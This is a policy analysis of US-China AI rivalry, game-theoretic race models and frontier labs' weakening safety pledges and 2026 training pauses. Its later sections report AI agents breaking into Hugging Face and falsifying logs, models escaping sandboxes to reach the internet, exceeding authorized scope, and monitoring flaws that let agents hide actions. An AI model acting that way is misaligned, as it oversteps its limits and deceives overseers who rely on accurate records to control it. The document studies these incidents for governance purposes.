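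The condition that matters most for AI is probably that biological weapons were worth little to a country with nuclear weapons. Governments expect a great deal from advanced AI, so the precedent offers little hope that they will give it up. But a chatbot that can teach an amateur to make a pathogen is of almost no use to either army. An agreement to keep that ability out of public models would be much more like the 1972 ban on biological weapons than an agreement to stop building superintelligence would be. It would also be easier to check, because each government could test the other's public models.

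### A strategy that uses the threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the threat framing as given and tries to use it to restrain the race. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their plan has three parts:

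- Deterrence. The great powers would each threaten to disable any rival project that tried to reach superintelligence alone. They could start with spying and covert sabotage and, if those failed, attack the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think something like it already exists.
- Non-proliferation. Governments would keep track of advanced chips much as they do of nuclear material, and companies would guard their weights and build safeguards into their models. The main aim is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.
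- Competition. The United States would still try to stay strong, for example by making more of its own chips and bringing AI into its armed forces.

Non-proliferation relies on a shared interest, because Beijing has as much to fear from terrorists as Washington does. Deterrence relies on the two governments' fear of each other. If each expects the other to misuse a superintelligence, each has a motive to stop the other from building it, and neither can safely race ahead. Misalignment gives them the same motive, since an AI that escaped its developers in one country could attack the other. Under this scheme, the fear that critics blame for the race gives both governments a reason to slow it.

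The main objection is that a government would not know when to act. In 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, but no photograph can show that a model is about to start improving itself. A government that attacks too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial product. If it waits too long, the model may already be able to defend itself, or its developer may have copied it to other sites. The plan's non-proliferation measures make the timing even harder to judge, because protecting a laboratory from thieves also makes it harder for a rival's spies to watch.

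Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the powers could agree in advance on how they would respond, and allow inspections that protect commercial secrets. That would reduce the danger of a mistake, but it would require some of the trust that deterrence is supposed to replace. Deterrence also only gains time. In November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If he is right, somebody still has to use that time to solve the problem of control.

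### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have taken three main steps together on AI since 2024. The Trump administration calls AI "SI", short for "super intelligence".

| Date | Step | Main concern | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. | An AI that fails or acts on its own. | A political statement. |
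| September 2026 | Trump and Xi announce a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. | Loss of control and non-state misuse, judging by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account. | Separate announcements by each government. |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that a person must be involved in major military decisions, according to Bessent. | An AI that fails or acts on its own. | A spoken understanding. |

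None of these steps is legally binding. The first was a small concession for the United States, which had already announced in 2022 that it would keep a person involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. That step also does not remove the danger of a faulty or misaligned system, because a president who makes the final decision may still rely on a false warning from an AI.

The September channel may have broader uses. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent said the talks could deal with AI agents that nobody can control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would expect rivals to share these two dangers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of the dialogue side by side. The wording is almost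 the same, except that the Chinese text has "AI" where the American one has "SI".

The announcements left most practical questions open. The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and the two governments had not decided which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026). The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*.

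In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need a way to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on severe physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks.

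An accident may look like an attack, and a government caught hacking its rival could use an incident channel to blame a runaway model. Good records of the model's actions might show whether the incident was an accident, but an AI can tamper with them. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The channel would work better if each side could examine the other's evidence.

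Bessent's agenda included non-state misuse, but worry about misaligned or badly controlled agents, like those in that incident, may have done at least as much to make the channel seem necessary to the two governments. Those agents were not following orders from a terrorist or a foreign government. Triolo thinks a similar event, in which an agent gets into computers in either country without permission, is a likely reason to use the channel.

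On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). This exchange could do more for safety margins than anything else the two governments discussed, because developers that know how to test for a danger are more likely to find it in time. But developers with better methods could still release models before the results are in. At the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

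### Cooperation in the middle of a race

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued its restrictions on rented chips. Although Beijing had objected to the restrictions, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This suggests that talks can continue despite hostile measures.

The next day, on the American television channel CNBC, Bessent announced the understanding about military decisions. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's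 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments have not said how they would check compliance.

How much a human decision-maker adds depends on the answers. An officer with a few seconds and no independent information may approve whatever the system recommends, a problem Sky News Arabia raises in its report on the understanding. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their enemies. A rule that slowed those decisions enough for careful review would reduce that advantage.

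In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He cited misuse as a reason to compete minutes after praising an agreement on human control. He saw no conflict between the two, and there need not be one as long as the agreement restricts how armies use AI and does not limit the pace of development. Before the September summit, Trump had written of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

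Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be about as much as US-China relations allow. He says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder, but that talks could still help each government understand the risks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appeared to be the main unresolved issue.

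## How rivalry and the size of the lead affect safety

Bessent thinks the American lead protects the United States, and supporters of chip controls hope a larger lead would leave time for safety work. Critics of threat framing worry more that measures to protect the lead may cause hostility. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of an AI race that includes both the lead and the hostility, so their effects on safety can be compared.

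### A race between two teams

In the model, each team has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's level of safety is *s*, its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

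Every team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader would like to take full precautions, but the more it takes, the easier it is to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has two options:

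- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* minus the lead. It then wins, and gets about *s* minus the lead.

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − lead is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > lead/*e*. The most safety the leader can choose without making it worthwhile to overtake is therefore the lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than enmity. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the leading team.

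| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Doubling enmity triples the risk here, and doubling the lead as well brings it back down. Threat framing therefore raises the risk in this model if it increases enmity proportionally more than the lead. If a government uses alarm about China to pass chip controls that widen its lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but enmity doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, the risk rises from 20% to 40%. If enmity rose only to 0.3, the risk would fall to zero.

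Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity matters in the calculation above, because the leader prefers to win however it feels about its rival. So if the United States is ahead, American speeches about China increase the risk only if they make China more hostile or more afraid of an American victory. The critics' argument then depends on its third link, the rival's response. Reassuring China about what would happen to it after an American victory could also improve safety as much as widening the lead.

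The formula describes the safest of several stable outcomes. If the follower takes no precautions, a leader with a lead of 0.2 has to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, which makes the risk 80% at any level of enmity. Persuading officials that a rival is reckless could therefore reduce safety even if nobody becomes more hostile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a similar danger, that countries may be less willing to slow down for safety if they think others are not taking comparable measures.

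### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that talent and resources largely decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. The table shows what their formulas give when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 |
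|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 5% | 4% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

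Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the race. The danger when all capabilities are public comes from the runner-up being close behind the leader, whereas if teams know only their own, a team that knows it is weak may take more risks and win.

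Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) are more favourable to openness in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that one is far ahead and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. They find that, on balance, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Aschenbrenner expects the race to superintelligence to be this decisive, so openness may not reduce risk in the case that matters most.

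False information can be worse than none. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability. In the two-team race with enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead would cut its safety from 0.8 to 0.2. If no Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" existed, Sam Altman's claim about one encouraged this kind of mistake.

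### When safety research makes a race more dangerous

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model makes a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) instead models two states that learn as the race goes on. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but is also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

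Stafford and colleagues open with the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller thought that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were flawed, but his colleagues still worried about a catastrophe until the first test in July 1945. Stafford and colleagues attribute the decision to build the bomb partly to fear that Germany would build one first. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so this fear can't explain why the Americans went ahead with the test.

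In their model, enmity never makes the race safer, but the effect of the lead is more complicated than in the two-team formula. A follower that is weak or only moderately hostile waits, which makes the race safer than if the two were level. A capable and very hostile follower may deploy an unsafe system because it has no other chance of winning, and this can push the leader to take more risks too. In that case, the danger falls if the follower catches up. Chip controls that leave a hostile China somewhat behind but still in the race could therefore make it more reckless.

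Safety research can also backfire, because states may deploy a safer technology sooner. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states wait. Below about 17%, both deploy it immediately. Reducing the risk per deployment from 21% to 16% therefore raises the chance that the whole race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

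Further safety research eventually lowers the risk again, and does so sooner when enmity is high, because very hostile states would have deployed the technology anyway. Safety research is therefore still worthwhile, but a small improvement may do less good than it seems, or even some harm, if governments treat it as a reason to hurry. The US AI Action Plan poses some of this risk, because its research on interpretability and control is meant to help the armed forces use AI.

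### Why competitors don't stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if he knew every competitor would do the same. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use these remarks to introduce a model of two competing firms. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's improves. Each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. A firm that stops advancing still earns money from what it has already built.

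While the risk of disaster is low, each firm keeps racing regardless of what the other does. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop, but only if the other stops too. If firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue. If they are slow to learn of each other's decisions, both may race forever, in which case a disaster is certain.

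The outcome also depends on trust. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, even two sensible firms race until disaster. At intermediate levels, they may stop at once or never stop. When trust is high, they very rarely race forever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop.

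Fudenberg and Koh say the two players could also be the United States and China. An official who insists that China will never slow down is describing the rival that never stops. Other officials who believe this have little reason to stop either. This is another way threat framing can cause harm, and it doesn't require enmity, since Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profit. But exchanging testing methods or reporting incidents might build enough trust for both countries to hold back.

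Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition between companies adds to the danger in the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of disaster, which Gan interprets as misalignment. A common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of disaster to 4.1%.

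The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so Gan presents his results as illustrations. His comparison of policies is more useful than the absolute numbers. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still race, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. If one laboratory slowed down alone, its rivals would also slow down, but by less. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six American companies accepted safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, and in his model it doesn't slow the race.

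In Gan's model, laboratories race because each wants a commercial prize and bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit, or 69% if Gan assumes a 25% chance of disaster at full speed instead of 75%. Neither cause depends on a foreign enemy. If Gan is roughly right, ending threat framing would leave much of the pressure on safety in place.

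Fear of a disaster may not be enough to slow the race either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect to lose from AGI on average. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which players deploy AI early, however large the shared catastrophe would be, because they lose so much by coming second.

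*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that a trade between the leader and the follower could prevent a race. The follower gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Both may then keep the bargain out of self-interest. When the rewards of winning are high, however, whether the bargain can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

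### How people behave in simulated races

All these models assume that players calculate their interests well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave. They paired participants for at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

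Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but players facing maximums of 60% and 90% behaved about the same. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

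This fits the idea that a lead allows caution and that a rival's recklessness spreads. But the researchers had not planned these analyses, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. Also, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI, is a richer but less controlled source. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Normally, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams divide their research effort and choose policy actions, some in secret. If a team deploys an extremely advanced AI at the end, a dice roll helps decide whether the AI is safe.

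Most games had 8 to 12 players. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university classes. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI risk. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Several patterns recurred:

- Companies almost always raced when their research was public. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves.
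- American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing.
- Teams often stole AI models or research secrets, sometimes late enough to overturn the race.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it.
- In quite a few games, the side that was losing attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

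No team delayed deploying its final AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Players sometimes paused before reaching AGI, and those games often ended better.

The two-team formula leaves out the danger of such attacks. It assumes that a follower can respond to a large lead only by cutting corners or giving up, so a larger lead is always at least as safe as a smaller one. In the games, the follower could also use cyberattacks or military force. The facilitators concluded that good outcomes often required an agreement that the winner would respect the other side's independence and political system. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such a promise lowers the follower's enmity if the follower believes it.

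The games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The people who designed the games also ran them, and wrote up their own impressions using records from only 17 of the 43 games. Some results were partly built in. For example, the designers made companies outpace governments that failed to act early. Players also had less to lose than real executives, who would risk their lives and their companies by deploying an unsafe AI. Even so, it is worrying that so many players who knew about the danger never chose to wait at the end.

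### Adding misuse to the race

The formal models share some simplifications that limit what they can show about policy. Most have a single prize, although in the games several teams often reached advanced AI at the same time. In the models, safety work usually only takes time or reduces performance, whereas some real safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone.

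It is also unclear how to measure the models' main quantities. Enmity has no unit, and estimates of America's lead differ from one skill to another. Officials can therefore use the models to judge whether a policy is likely to raise or lower the risk, but not by how much.

Armstrong and colleagues' model also has no separate term for misuse. If a dictator builds a perfectly obedient AI and conquers his neighbours with it, the model treats this as a safe victory. Enmity covers both the neighbours' loss and any resentment they would feel if a harmless rival won. Combining the two makes it hard to tell when fear of misuse is a good reason to race.

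A simple extension separates the two. Let *a* be the chance of a misalignment disaster and *m* the chance of a misuse catastrophe, and assume that at most one of them happens. Set the harm of the first at 1 and the harm of the second at *M*. The expected harm is then *a* + *mM*. Racing raises *a* and may lower *m*, so it is worthwhile if the reduction in *m*, multiplied by *M*, is greater than the increase in *a*. These invented figures show how the answer can change:

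| | Chance of misalignment disaster | Chance of misuse catastrophe | Racing is worthwhile if *M* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5% | 30% | – |
| Race, and the rival does not speed up | 15% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Race, and the rival speeds up | 15% | 25% | 2 |

In the second row, racing triples the misalignment risk but is still rational if a misuse catastrophe would be more than half as bad as a misalignment disaster. Critics of racing therefore need to show more than that it makes misalignment more likely. Katzke and Futerman make a similar comparison, between a 10% risk and a 20% risk, but they treat the two disasters as equally bad.

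In the third row, the rival's response cancels most of the benefit, and racing is worthwhile only if misuse would be more than twice as bad as losing control of AI. I think few people who take human extinction from misaligned AI seriously would believe misuse is that much worse. The type of misuse also matters, because if racing gives terrorists more models to steal, *m* goes up and racing is a mistake however terrible their attacks would be.

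Threat framing can distort this calculation by making misuse seem more likely than it is. Suppose officials believe the estimates in the second row, but the true chance of a misuse catastrophe without racing is 15%, not 30%. Racing then reduces misuse risk by 5 percentage points instead of 20, and the true threshold for *M* is 2. But officials who underestimate the danger of misuse could hold back when racing would be justified.

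Some policies avoid the trade-off. Better protection against theft can lower the chance of misuse and, by preserving the leader's advantage, leave more time for alignment work. Other policies reverse the trade-off. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the common limit, because nobody could get ahead. But foreign rivals would also see the findings, as he points out, and criminals could read them too. Full openness could therefore reduce misalignment risk and still be a bad policy if it made misuse much easier.

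## Whether safety margins have shrunk

The race models predict that competitors under pressure will cut their precautions. A laboratory's safety margin has shrunk if it tests new AI models for less time, makes weaker promises, or releases a model with a serious problem it knows about but hasn't fixed. The margin can also shrink while the precautions stay the same, because a more capable model can do more damage before anyone notices the problem.

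### Testing time and unsolved problems

In the clearest report of shorter testing, the *Financial Times* wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. The newspaper linked this to competition between developers. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, although automated tests mostly look for problems somebody has already thought of.

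How often a company tests its models is a poorer measure. In October 2024 Anthropic started allowing six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made its teams test less thoroughly.

By late 2026 OpenAI was describing a move towards more caution. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before it reaches customers. It also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and admits that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

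Releases despite unsolved problems are the hardest to count because companies choose which findings to publish. In October 2026, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI had less protection than it thought, which comparing testing times would not have revealed. It doesn't seem to have taken this risk knowingly.

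### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best evidence of a weaker promise is the third version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic said it would pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version dropped that pledge. In the text in force since July, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

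- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

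Neither description covers a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is the situation critics of racing fear most. Anthropic clarified in April that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that is only a statement of intent.

The two promises also take effect late. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July the company specified that the second condition is not met while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

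Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this has not happened yet. The argument applies equally to a careless developer in San Francisco or Beijing, so the new policy is evidence that competition weakens promises, but it is not much evidence about whether fear of a foreign enemy does.

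The old pledge was weaker than it looked because it always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause was likely.

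They say the real change is in the starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong future protections but reserve the right to weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it promises weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft of model weights by well-equipped states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

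The old rules gave Anthropic a motive to find its models harmless, because declaring that one had become dangerous could have forced the company into very costly measures. Under the new arrangement, it publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models and explains why it is going ahead. Williams and Freund came to view the update more favourably for this reason, but they worry that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker promises without the reports.

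OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirms the danger has changed and publicly discloses the adjustment. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

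### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back more than they had promised to, even as their written promises grew weaker. Most of the decisions below followed incidents in which AI agents escaped the environments their developers had set for them or went beyond their assigned tasks. The reasons given are the companies' own. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes the first decision, and Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* covers Anthropic's.

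| Date | Decision | Reason given | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training of its most advanced models. | Agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. | Misalignment and misuse |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models. | A research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. | Misalignment |
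| September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. | It needed more time to meet its safety standards. | Misalignment |
| November | Anthropic moves the start of its next model's training to January. | It wanted to protect the weights better and improve alignment. | Theft and misalignment |
| By November | Anthropic postpones the general release of some advanced models. | They did not meet its standards for more capable models. | Probably misuse |

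Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer, according to its August post on improving its alignment and security efforts. Reuters reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope during internal tests. In mid-November, OpenAI was still citing the model as an example of one it was holding back.

Fear of misuse may explain some of this restraint, but misalignment appears in more of the decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, neither about criminals or spies. One is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The other is the Hugging Face break-in, which he thinks could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

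Sceptics question whether anyone can verify that Anthropic delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see the new one. Anthropic alone also decides when its preparations are good enough. But the company had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its November share sale, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. In the same document, it warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

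Customers noticed little effect from the delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. The delay affects a future model, so any loss of revenue would come later. Anthropic may have given up more by its earlier decision to hold Mythos back from February to June. Amodei has said that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

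Changes in staffing and computing are harder to dismiss than changes to a private schedule. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees into work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more. Most of the first group came from the teams that make its models more capable or run them. This shift adds people to alignment, whereas the earlier rush to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards may have taken people away from it. Constantin reports that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% to computing costs.

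The companies were more cautious at the end of 2026 than at the start, but their safety margins may still have shrunk. OpenAI's September pause lasted only 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and during it the company's test agents found new ways to escape from their isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training. If AI is advancing as fast as Amodei believes, six weeks provides less safety relative to the danger than it would have two years ago.

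### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

Commercial competition could explain the weaker promises and shorter tests even if competition with China played no part. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning this race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leading company might favor a slowdown to keep its lead, but that can't be the only reason the idea appealed to the industry, because Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported it, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

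The size of each lead helps to distinguish pressure from American rivals from pressure to stay ahead of China. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. If Anthropic's nearest American rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. A company that refuses to wait six weeks is therefore worried mostly about its American rivals.

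Competition with China matters more for long delays than for short ones. Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but that is longer than his estimate of the American lead. A delay that long would risk letting China overtake the United States, unless Chinese developers also chose to slow down or depended so much on copying American models that they had to.

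Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the Chinese threat as one reason for rejecting a full stop: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely. So here a threat framing limits how much safety a laboratory is willing to ask for. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. Anthropic itself has argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it. If that is right, they have room for some delay.

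Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of what rivalry costs. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable successors, while safety research with the model can start at once. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. A wait that all competitors share costs none of them their place, so a company can accept a longer one. (Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, so some of the gap may reflect doubt about how useful the waiting is.)

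### Federal rules and the White House accord

A law could remove much of the commercial pressure by binding all American developers at once. Amodei's proposal would require risk assessments and independent testing, and would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that is too dangerous. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Companies cannot easily replace such a law with a private agreement. Amodei says some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need government support.

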